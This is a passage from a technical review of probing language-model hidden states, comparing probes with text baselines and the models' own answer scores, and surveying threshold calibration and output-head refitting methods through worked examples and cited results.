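
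The decision probe reached 0.976 after the reasoning. But by then the hidden state also reflects everything the model has written, so the probe may only be detecting a conclusion already stated in the text. Comparing the probe with the text classifier can't rule this out, because the classifier was given only the prompt. A classifier trained on the written reasoning would be a fairer comparison.

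Testing a probe within one type of scenario is also a weaker check than testing it on whole groups held out from training. A probe trained on the short reconstructed contexts fell close to chance on full conversations. New probes trained on full conversations found a modest signal before the model began reasoning, which the text baseline missed, so even the negative result depends on the kind of input.

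Text baselines are especially hard to beat when a probe predicts whether a model will answer correctly, because a question's text often shows how difficult it is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states added about 3 percentage points or less to the best baseline built from the prompt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a probe gained about 0.05 AUC over features of the question. To control for difficulty, it then paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, but DeBERTa, a separate text model, did so in about 72%.

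Probes on hidden states sometimes clearly outperform text classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict what kind of capability a query requires, and tested them on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes correctly predicted the feature that the wording disguised 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text classifiers.

A related control removes part of the model's input. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, a probe with an AUC of 0.962 still reached 0.817 when the model was given the conclusion without its premises, so much of the score came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the false conclusion used the same words as the true one but with their roles swapped, removing the premises cut the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592. This larger drop is much better evidence that the model had computed whether the conclusion followed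 from the premises.

### When the answer gives itself away

The problem gets worse when a model writes its answer freely, because the visible answer can reveal whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion of a logical argument. They compared probes on the hidden states with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, covering its length, format and completeness. They first labelled the answers by keywords and later used two language models as judges, which agreed on at least 99% of answers.

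| Labels | Ten visible features (AUC) | Hidden-state probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict standard, 4B model | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judges, lenient standard, 4B model | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the visible features with the hidden states did not improve the results. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible without access to their internals. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every hidden-state probe even before the answer began.

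The keyword labels partly measured the wording of the answers, so a probe could predict them from any hidden state that tracked wording, even if that state held no information about correctness. Testing on new logical structures does not expose the error, because the labels there have the same flaw. When judges replaced keyword matching, measured strict correctness fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

Villuri and colleagues argue that this kind of experiment cannot show hidden knowledge while the visible text explains the probe's success equally well. They don't claim that the hidden states contained no knowledge. Their challenge to earlier studies of freely written answers is fair, though their own models failed in an unusually visible way. Ten surface features would probably do worse on short factual answers, where a wrong name looks much like a right one.

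### The model's own scores as a baseline

The most useful comparison for choosing a repair is with the model's own answer scores. If a probe only matches the margin between those scores, a new threshold could recover everything the probe found. In the logic test, the probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Comparing the probe with the models' raw answers would have made its advantage look much larger for the small model, because training gives the probe a well-placed threshold, which the small model lacked. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

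### Replacing what the probe reads

A probe can pass all of these tests and still detect information that the model doesn't use. When Peng and Nuchged replaced the decodable emotion in speech models, few answers changed. Many researchers use a simpler test: they delete the probe's direction from the hidden state and check whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can wrongly suggest either that the model uses the information or that it doesn't.

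Suppose a hidden state stores the answer twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y). The model's accuracy collapses if it also reads the first number, but doesn't change if it reads the second. Either way, the answer remains in the second number, where a new probe would find it. In the small sequence models that Jiang checked, refitted probes recovered their original accuracy every time. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until linear probes could no longer decode the answer. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

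The model may also use only part of what a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many features, and ranked the features by their importance to the probe and to the model's True/False margin. Removing features that ranked high for both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that were important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1%.

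The evidence needed from a probe depends on the repair. A new head can use information that the original model ignored, so the information only has to be decodable. Steering along a probe's direction works only if later layers respond to changes in that direction.

### An early account of the disagreement

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) tried to explain why probes are more accurate than a model's outputs. It tested two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions, and the gap in accuracy varied widely. On CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from web searches, the figures were 61.8% and 62.5%.

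The paper sorts disagreements between the probe and the model by confidence. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, though the term does not imply intent here. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model do well on different questions. Only CREAK had a significant amount of "deception". The paper attributes much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. A weighted average of the model's and probe's probabilities, with the weight fitted, beat the probe alone in four of six cases.

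The probes had also trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe on the original model by 4.0 points on CREAK and 6.9 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. On BoolQ the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead.

*Cognitive Dissonance* used one prompt per experiment and compared the probes with the models' raw choices, so GPT-J's near-chance answers on CREAK could have come from a misplaced threshold or from scores that lacked the evidence. The rules later fitted by Villuri and colleagues and by Peng and Nuchged can distinguish these two causes. The paper also suggests that a better prompt would change the results, especially on CREAK.

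### What to demand before a repair

An engineer should ask for at least the following before acting on a probe result:

- labels from exact rules or careful judges, never from word overlap alone;
- test data with new speakers, templates or topics, and a layer, prompt and probe chosen without looking at it;
- a random-label control tied to whatever recurs in the data;
- a text classifier that sees everything the model has read or written up to the position of the probe;
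- the best rule fitted to the model's own answer scores, trained and tested on the same splits.

If the text classifier matches the probe, it may be the easier repair, since it needs no access to the model. Anyone who plans to steer the model should also replace the decoded component and compare the effect with that of replacing the same number of random directions. If they delete the component instead, they need to refit the probe to confirm that the information is gone.

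## Correcting thresholds and label preferences

The smallest repair adds a constant to each answer's score before the software picks the highest one. If s_y(x) is the score of answer y for input x, measured as a logit or a log-probability, the corrected choice is

ŷ(x) = argmax_y [s_y(x) + c_y]

Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which answer scores highest, so a task with K answers has K − 1 constants to set. With only YES and NO, setting the single constant moves the threshold, so the software answers YES when the margin exceeds some value τ instead of zero. The correction shifts every margin equally and leaves the inputs in the same order, so it can only help if inputs whose right answer is YES already tend to have higher margins than those whose right answer is NO.

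The main methods differ in how they set the constants and in the data they need.

| Method | Constant added to the score of answer y | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted threshold | The value that gives the best accuracy | Labelled examples |
| Median-centring, for two answers | Minus the median margin, added to the margin | Unlabelled examples, half of them YES |
| Matching a target distribution | The value that brings y's share of the predictions closest to an assumed share | Unlabelled examples and the assumed shares |
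| Batch centring | Minus the average score of y over a batch | Unlabelled examples |
| Content-free calibration | Minus the log-probability of y for a dummy input such as "N/A" | One or more dummy inputs |
| Option-prior removal | Minus the log of the model's average preference for the letter y | A few questions, each run with its options in several orders |
| Domain-conditional scoring | Minus the log-probability of y after a short generic prompt | One extra run per answer |

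Median-centring also works for other base rates. If 30% of the right answers are YES, the threshold is the value that 30% of the margins exceed.

### Estimating the constants

An engineer who has labelled examples can try different thresholds on them. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a few labelled film reviews and asked it to label another one Positive or Negative. With one such prompt, the model often gave negative reviews more than a 50% probability of being Positive. Labelling a review Positive only when that probability was above 68% would have been right for 94% of the validation reviews.

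The best threshold depends on the prompt. Reversing the order of two example reviews lowered the accuracy of a smaller GPT-3 model from 88.5% to 51.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the model's bias toward answers that are frequent among the examples, answers that appear near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in the training text.

Their correction needs no labels. They replaced the review with a dummy input, "N/A", which should make the two answers equally likely, but GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%. They then divided each answer's probability by its probability for the dummy input, which is the same as subtracting a constant from each answer's log probability. In this example, a review now counts as Positive only if GPT-3 gives that answer a probability above 61.8%. Using an average over several dummy inputs, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's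 accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%, with no examples in the prompt.

Accuracy depends on the choice of dummy input. On film reviews, "the" gave 69.1% and "the man." gave 79.4%, compared with 66.5% for the uncorrected model. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, identify a worse problem in tasks that compare two texts, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both texts are "N/A", the model's scores reflect the apparent match between them as well as its usual preference, so subtracting those scores can introduce a new bias. Using random words instead of "N/A" failed on the same task.

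Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the preference by averaging each answer's score over a batch of real inputs, and they can update the average as more inputs arrive. On 13 classification tasks with Google's PaLM 2 models, this method had the highest average accuracy of the corrections they compared. Peng and Nuchged used a similar correction for speech models. Both methods correct by the wrong amount if one answer really is more common.

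Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner estimate of a model's label preferences, because the options can be reordered. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed that accuracy depends heavily on which letter labels the correct answer. LLaMA-30B answered 53.1% of MMLU exam questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to position A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to position D.

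The PriDe method assumes that a model's preference for a letter and its preference for an answer's content add on the log scale. Suppose a question has two options, Paris and Rome. The margin of A over B is 3 when Paris is option A, and −1 when Rome is. If β is the preference for the letter A and c is the preference for Paris, then β + c = 3 and β − c = −1, so β = 1 and c = 2. PriDe subtracts β and keeps c.

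With four options, PriDe runs a question in four rotated orders, so that each answer appears once under each letter. The content then contributes equally to every letter's average log-probability, and any difference between those averages is the letter preference:

prior(letter) = softmax of the letter's average log-probability over the four orders

PriDe averages this prior over a small sample of questions and applies it to the rest. Estimating it from 5% of the questions adds about 15% to the computation. Because each answer appears under every letter, PriDe, unlike batch centring, doesn't have to assume that the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

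Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models. The estimated priors transferred reasonably well between subjects, but accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the new questions were very different. The researchers therefore recommend re-estimating the priors after a predictable change of domain. PriDe mostly changed answers the model had little confidence in, often to the option it had ranked second. PriDe does not apply to fixed labels such as true and false, because swapping the order of those words does not swap their meanings.

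### When answers are phrases

Another problem with longer answers is that a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including strings that aren't among the options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Much of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so it can score lower than "puddle" even if the model strongly favours some kind of bath.

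Holtzman and colleagues compare each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short generic prompt:

score(y) = log P(y | question) − log P(y | generic prompt)

For everyday-knowledge questions, the generic prompt was "? the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic prompt, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.001. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 100 times more likely and "puddle" only 4 times, so the method chooses "whirlpool bath". The correction is still a constant for each string, but it works when every question has different options, and it needs no examples.

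Correcting the score raises accuracy on some datasets and lowers it on others, so it is not a safe default. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% when the software picked the most probable option, 43.8% when it averaged log-probabilities over each option's tokens, and 58.0% with the corrected score. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, the correction lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

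*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple way to rule out this kind of competition for a given question. Competing strings cannot have changed the choice if their combined probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if those options have probabilities of 55% and 30%, the remaining 15% is too small to close the 25-point gap. The paper also reports that constraining a model to put more probability on the listed options does not always make it more accurate.

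### A model that always answers YES

The logic test by Villuri and colleagues measures how much a single constant can recover. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, even when the researchers changed the order of the options. Of the 600 invalid conclusions, 527 reversed a statement, 46 swapped in another entity from the premises, and 27 exchanged parts of the conclusion.

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
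|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, YES and NO logits compared | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, logits compared with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the smallest model, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues always tested the threshold on a logical structure they had not used to fit it, and the fitted value stayed close to 2.93. Median-centring, which used only the fact that half the conclusions were valid, also reached 81.0%.

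No threshold could have done much better. The average margins of valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves of equal width that far apart, the best threshold is right about 80.5% of the time. The rest of the loss came from the direction the head reads, which separated the two groups only 75% as well as the best probe direction. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two directions separated the groups equally well.

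Content-free calibration reached only 55.9%, and its estimate of the label preference moved by two standard deviations depending on the dummy text. The bias evidently depends on having real premises and conclusions in the prompt, so dummy text does not reproduce it.

The larger models did not have this fault. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the margins were already centred near zero, so changing the threshold made almost no difference. The 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy in free text because some responses contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues attribute its improvement from 85% to 94% to calibration, but comparing the two logits without a fitted threshold gave 94.3%, and fitting a threshold gave 94.2%. The improvement came from comparing logits instead of reading the answer from free text.

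### What changes with the prompt

Villuri and colleagues tested whether thresholds explain why models are sensitive to prompts. They ran five models from three families with three phrasings of the question, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations. In the 90 configurations where the labels were meaningful words, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, the models scored at chance.

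Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a model whose margins all lie on one side of zero always gives the same answer and must score 50% on a balanced test. The stable ranking of the conclusions by margin is more informative. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC. Fitting a threshold for each configuration also reduced the standard deviation of the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2.

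An engineer therefore must refit the threshold whenever the prompt changes. A threshold fitted on one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on another phrasing with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

Examples in the prompt can also recentre the margins around zero. Villuri and colleagues added four worked examples and remeasured the same conclusions, excluding the two structures that supplied the examples. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79, so the examples reordered some conclusions, but most of the gain in accuracy came from recentring.

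Letting the small model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering helped more than changing the threshold, and it answered correctly 90.2% of the time. No threshold on the original margin could have reached that accuracy, which suggests that the extra text let the model compute something new.

The other 30 configurations used arbitrary symbols, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With these symbols, the larger models' margins could have the wrong sign. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so valid conclusions almost always scored lower than invalid ones. Accuracy stayed at about 50% after the threshold was moved. Reversing the sign of the margin would raise the AUC to 0.97, but the engineer would need some labelled examples to find out that the sign was wrong. It is easier to use meaningful labels when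 they are available.

### A task with little to recover

A repair method should also fail when there is nothing to repair. Villuri and colleagues tested this with their maze task, in which the model checks where an ant ends up on a grid. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so a probe given only the claimed position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so neither a threshold nor a new readout would have helped much. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the maze task, the margin's AUC was 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

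The small model's result was different on paths of two or three moves. The probe reached 0.704, but the margin reached only 0.587. The hidden states held some evidence about the right answer, but most of it was missing from the margin, so changing the threshold could not use it.

### Three answers and no labels

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, extended the test to tasks with three answers: true, false and unknown. They set one constant to zero and searched a grid for the other two, choosing the values that minimized

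Σ_y (q_y − π_y)²

where q_y is answer y's share of the corrected predictions on unlabelled examples and π_y is its assumed share, here one third. They then kept the constants fixed and tested them on other examples.

One logic puzzle, whose right answer was "true", shows the effect on the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5:

| | "true" | "false" | "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the correction | −5.89 | −6.18 | −3.49 |
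| Constant added | +3.25 | +1.55 | 0 |
| Score after the correction | −2.64 | −4.63 | −3.49 |

"Unknown" originally led "true" by 2.40. After the correction, "true" beats "unknown" if it originally trailed by less than 3.25, so it wins here. "False" would have had to trail "unknown" by less than 1.55 to beat it.

The researchers used four kinds of task. The first is a set of logic puzzles with nonsense words ("Every marn is a pavo"), which they reworded for the test. ProofWriter contains similar puzzles in ordinary English. ANLI contains statements that people wrote to mislead language models, and FOLIO contains formal logic problems written in English.

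| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense-word logic | Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3% | 38.1% | 272 | 224 |
| Nonsense-word logic | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 57.0% | 351 | 114 |
| Nonsense-word logic | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3% | 60.2% | 371 | 102 |
| ProofWriter | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 65.3% | 478 | 158 |
| ProofWriter | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.4% | 67.8% | 474 | 130 |
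| ANLI | Qwen3.5-4B | 47.8% | 57.1% | 149 | 56 |
| FOLIO | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.5% | 56.5% | 407 | 176 |
| FOLIO | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.8% | 63.8% | 437 | 146 |

The two larger models in this table gained between 9 and 34 percentage points. The 2-billion-parameter model gained only about 5 on the nonsense-word puzzles. The correction also introduces errors on some questions whose right answer is "unknown".

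Estimating the two constants requires little data. With 25 unlabelled examples, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 58.0% on the nonsense-word puzzles and 67.5% on ProofWriter, within about two points of the results with 1,000 examples. All 30 random samples of 25 examples improved accuracy on both tasks. On ANLI, where the same model already scored 63.8% without a correction, constants from 25 examples lowered accuracy on average, and only 6 of the 30 samples improved it.

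Yan and colleagues also checked whether the gains came only from spreading the predictions more evenly. They shuffled the corrected predictions among the questions, which kept the number of each answer the same. The shuffled predictions were right about 33% of the time, so the gains depended on which questions received which answers. They also tested the correction on only the 576 ProofWriter questions that a classifier based on word frequencies got wrong. With constants from 25 examples, the two larger models were right on 62.2% and 64.3% of these, up from 36.6%.

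The correction was less reliable outside the Qwen family. On ProofWriter, OLMo-2-1B rose from 36.2% to 56.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 33.3% to 47.7%, but two Pythia models showed no reliable gain. A probe on the larger one, Pythia-12B, reached 65% on ProofWriter, so the problem was in its readout, but no constant could correct it.

### Losing the answer while adding up its score

Some of the collapse towards "unknown" came from how Yan and colleagues scored the answers. They had the model assign a probability to each complete answer string, which consisted of the label and a closing tag, and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

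s_y(x) = Σ_t log p(token t of y | prompt and earlier tokens of y)

On the reworded nonsense-word puzzles, a probe at the 9-billion-parameter model's answer position was right 83.0% of the time. Accuracy fell to 57.4% when the answer was read from the logits of the three labels at the same position, and to 56.8% when it was read from the score of each label's first token. When the full string was scored, accuracy was 33.3%, and the answer was "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 questions.

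A label's full score is the sum of its token scores, so the later tokens must have favoured "unknown" strongly enough to override the model's preference at the first token. Label length alone does not explain this, because the same collapse occurred when scores were averaged over tokens and when the labels had equal numbers of tokens. If the labels begin with different tokens, comparing only the first tokens' scores avoids this loss without any fitting.

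### The cost of a wrong assumption

Yan and colleagues tested only on balanced data, where the assumed shares of one third were correct. When they varied the assumed shares slightly, the two larger models kept gains of at least 19 points on the nonsense-word puzzles and 28 on ProofWriter, so the assumption doesn't have to be exact. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test data with a very uneven distribution.

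Choosing constants that make each answer equally common could severely reduce accuracy when the right answers are not equally common. Suppose the right answer is "unknown" for 90 of 100 questions, "true" for 5 and "false" for 5. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 90%. With the constants, it answers "unknown" only about 33 times. Even if all of those answers are right and it finds every true and false case, it scores about 43%.

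An engineer cannot tell from unlabelled scores whether a model answers "unknown" too often or most of the questions are unanswerable. Without knowing the base rate, the engineer needs a labelled sample from the setting where the model will run. A few dozen examples may be enough to set one or two constants, and the engineer could also use them to detect a reversed margin.

### How much hidden knowledge is a misplaced threshold

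Villuri and colleagues claim that the output logits already contain most of what earlier work calls "hidden knowledge." Their logic test supports this. In the smallest model, moving the decision threshold closed 31 points of the 40-percentage-point gap between the model's answers and the probe. In the largest model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the logit margin's.

That small remainder can still matter for individual errors. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 conclusions wrong in free text, and a probe trained on other structures classified 63.4% of them correctly. But the probe also got about 30 conclusions wrong that the model had got right, so replacing the model's answers with the probe's would raise overall accuracy only from 93.2% to 95.0%.

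Thresholds mattered less in other tests. The next table covers the logic test and the reworded nonsense-word puzzles. Its last column shows how much of the gap between the original answers and the probe was closed by the constants.

| Test and model | Original answers | After adding constants | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic test, Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 78% |
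| Nonsense-word logic, Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3% | 38.1% | 66.1% | 15% |
| Nonsense-word logic, Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 57.0% | 77.4% | 54% |
| Nonsense-word logic, Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3% | 60.2% | 83.0% | 54% |

The comparison is not perfectly even, because the probes for the nonsense-word puzzles learned from labelled examples, unlike the constants. Yan and colleagues also corrected the full-string scores, although the first-token scores may hold more evidence. But there are other exceptions. On the short maze paths, most of what the probe found was missing from the margin. In the speech models of Peng and Nuchged, even a rule that could both reweight and shift the scores closed only about 10 points of the 28-point gap on average.

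The claim is weakest for the factual questions that much of the earlier work relied on. Villuri and colleagues themselves report that *Inside-Out* compared hidden-state scores with the model's probabilities for candidate answers and still found a relative gap of 40%. Correcting each answer string by a constant might recover some of that gap, as it does for "whirlpool bath". Villuri and colleagues' own experiment with freely written answers can't settle the question, because the visible text predicted correctness as well as the probe did.

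## Refitting the output head on frozen features

If a probe can decode the right answer from a model's final hidden state, an engineer can fit new weights for the output head and leave the rest of the network unchanged. This can recover evidence that the model's answer scores don't contain, which adding constants to those scores can't do. It takes little more compute than training a probe, because the network only has to process each training example once.

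### How to fit a new head

The engineer freezes the network, runs it on N labelled examples, and saves the final hidden state h_i and the right answer y_i for each one. The new weights W and constants b are the ones that minimize

(1/N) Σ_i −log softmax(W h_i + b)_{y_i} + λ ‖W − W₀‖²

The first part is the cross-entropy, which falls as the right answers get higher probabilities. The second part penalizes weights that differ from W₀, with strength λ. With W₀ = 0, this is ordinary regularized regression. If W₀ holds the head's original weights, the new head stays close to the old one wherever changing it would not improve the fit to the data.

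The penalty matters because a head has far more weights than a few hundred examples can determine. A head that chooses among nine answers from a state with 4,096 numbers has 36,864 weights. As with a probe, the engineer should choose λ by testing on whole groups left out of the fit, such as new speakers or question templates.

If some cue usually accompanies an answer without being a reason for it, the training examples should also be balanced so that every combination of cue and answer carries equal weight.

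A head fitted this way is a linear probe on the final hidden state, so its accuracy on new data is the probe's accuracy, provided the software compares only the listed answers. When the model writes freely, the scores from the new rows are also compared with those of every other token in the vocabulary.

### Useful features with the wrong weights

The method has its roots in image classification. Suppose a classifier has to tell boats from cars, and its final hidden state holds two signals. One reflects the object's shape and points to the right answer 90% of the time. The other reflects whether there is water in the background, and in the training photos it points to the right answer 95% of the time. If the two signals err independently, the best weights are their log-odds:

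shape: log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.2
background: log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9

Whenever the signals disagree, the head follows the background. If the engineer refits the head on a balanced set, in which boats and cars appear equally often with and without water, the background no longer predicts the answer. Its weight becomes log(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, and the head decides by shape alone.

| Head | Typical photos (95%) | Unusual photos (5%) | All photos |
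|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on ordinary training photos | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Refitted on balanced photos | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The network already detected the shape before refitting, but its head gave the background too much weight. Refitting the head raises accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 0% to 90%, but lowers it by 5 points on photos with the original mix.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson made the general argument in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). Their method, deep feature reweighting, assumes that ordinary training already learns the relevant features well enough, and retrains only the last layer on a small data set with groups of equal size. In 2019, Kang and colleagues had retrained classifiers for rare classes on data in which each class appears equally often. An offset for each class may be enough if the head's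 only fault is a preference for common classes.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy for the worst group, but the classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations. This could happen in the toy example if the network stored only the sum of the two signals, because a boat on land and a car by the sea would both give zero, and no new weights could separate them. Balancing also removes only labelled cues, so a head can still use one that nobody noticed.

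### Retraining nine digit rows

The most detailed test of head refitting in a language model concerns counting. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short passages that mentioned cats among other animals and asked how many cats there were. The answers ran from 1 to 9, so each fit in a single token. When its choices were limited to the nine digit tokens, the model was right 13.7% of the time, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing.

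Probes did far better. Garcia used ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights, to predict the count from hidden states. From layer 2 onward, the predictions explained more than 99% of the variance in the counts. Rounding them to the nearest whole number gave the correct count 98.7% of the time.

Garcia then computed the cosine between the direction the probe uses and the head's rows for the digits. The cosine is 1 or −1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its average absolute value was at most 0.032 at every layer, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. Garcia concluded that the model encodes the count in a direction the head doesn't use.

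If so, changing the digit rows should help. Garcia retrained only those nine rows, which hold 36,864 of the head's roughly 622 million weights. For comparison, Garcia also kept the head fixed and trained LoRA additions to the attention query and value weights. The query weights help determine which positions each position draws information from, and the value weights determine what information it draws.

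| Change to Qwen3-8B | Trained weights | Best of nine digits | Best of all tokens | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 36,864 | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on attention | 7.67 million | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| Probe's prediction, rounded | 4,097 | 98.7% | not measured | 96.0% |

The 83.1% comes from five runs trained on a mixture of counting animals, counting letters and addition. Those runs ranged from 71.5% to 89.0%. Three runs trained only on counting animals reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

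Retraining the rows worked better on simpler tasks. When the model could choose only among digits, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 98.0% for counting letters and from 57.7% to 99.2% for counting the items in a list. Shuffling the trained rows among the digits removed the benefit. The gains also varied between models. Mistral-7B reached 92.0% on held-out prompts, while Pythia-410M reached only 31.4%.

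Refitting did harm where the head already worked. Qwen3-8B answered 70.2% of MMLU questions correctly with its original rows for the answer letters and 55.6% with retrained ones. The cosine similarities between the probe and the original rows were already 0.31 to 0.48. On grade-school math problems, probes detected almost nothing of the answer before the model began to write, and retrained rows barely helped.

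### Why free generation fell to zero

For all 600 test prompts, Qwen3-8B's highest-scoring first token was a non-digit, such as a space, a line break or a punctuation mark. In a separate experiment that allowed eight tokens, the unmodified model again never began with a digit, but it wrote one within the limit 99.7% of the time and got the count right 25.5% of the time. After Garcia refitted the digit rows by ridge regression, no response contained a digit within eight tokens.

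The repair therefore took away a weak ability that the model had before. The output head scores the tokens at every position, so rows fitted only at the end of the prompt also change the scores a few tokens later, where the model would have written its number.

Restricting the output to digits avoids the problem. With that restriction, the repaired model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.2% for the original. Applications that only need a digit can use the repair with this restriction.

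Garcia argues that free generation needs a change earlier in the network because every new token brings a new hidden state. But a one-digit answer takes only one token, and when Garcia trained the digit rows to score above the strongest competing token by a margin, the model chose the right digit from the entire vocabulary 60.3% of the time. Greedy decoding begins with the same choice, so these rows should also get about 60% in free generation on the same prompts. The 0% reported for free generation must therefore come from rows trained in another way or from different prompts. The study shows that a head trained without regard to other tokens fails in free generation, but it doesn't rule out other refitted heads.

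### Whether the fault lies in the head

Garcia gives two different diagnoses of the fault, a misaligned head and poor routing. Poor routing means that attention fails to carry the count from the animals' names to the last token in a usable form. Many of the probes read the average hidden state at the words being counted, but the head reads the last token, so a count that is easy to decode at those words may never reach the head.

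Some results support refitting the head. Garcia also probed the last token and again found an R² of at least 0.99 from layer 2 onward. A nine-way classifier trained on hidden states from the final layer was right every time, while the original head chose the right digit 10% of the time.

Other results suggest that nothing is wrong with the rows. Before any repair, the same nine rows gave the right digit for 93.3% of single-digit additions, so they can express a number the model has computed. After LoRA on attention, which left every row unchanged, the original head could also decode the count. The low cosine is also a poor predictor of errors. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 88.7% of counting questions written as ordinary prose, although the cosine was only 0.015.

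Changing either the output head or the features it reads can remove a mismatch between them. The success of nine new rows in the head shows that the final state holds usable evidence about the count. But neither that result nor the success of LoRA shows whether the head or attention caused the error.

LoRA also made the count more precise by the time it reached the head, raising the R² of a ridge probe at the final layer from 0.974 to 0.998. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, an R² of 0.974 leaves a typical error of about 0.42. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the probe's output gives the right digit only about 80% of the time. At 0.998, the typical error is about 0.12, and rounding almost never fails.

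Garcia tried to confirm the routing explanation by applying LoRA to different parts of the network, with one training run for each.

| Weights that LoRA changed | Accuracy in free generation | Median rank of the right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
| Attention keys | 49.5% | 1 |
| Attention outputs | 87.0% | 22 |
| Feed-forward layers | 96.0% | 3,384 |

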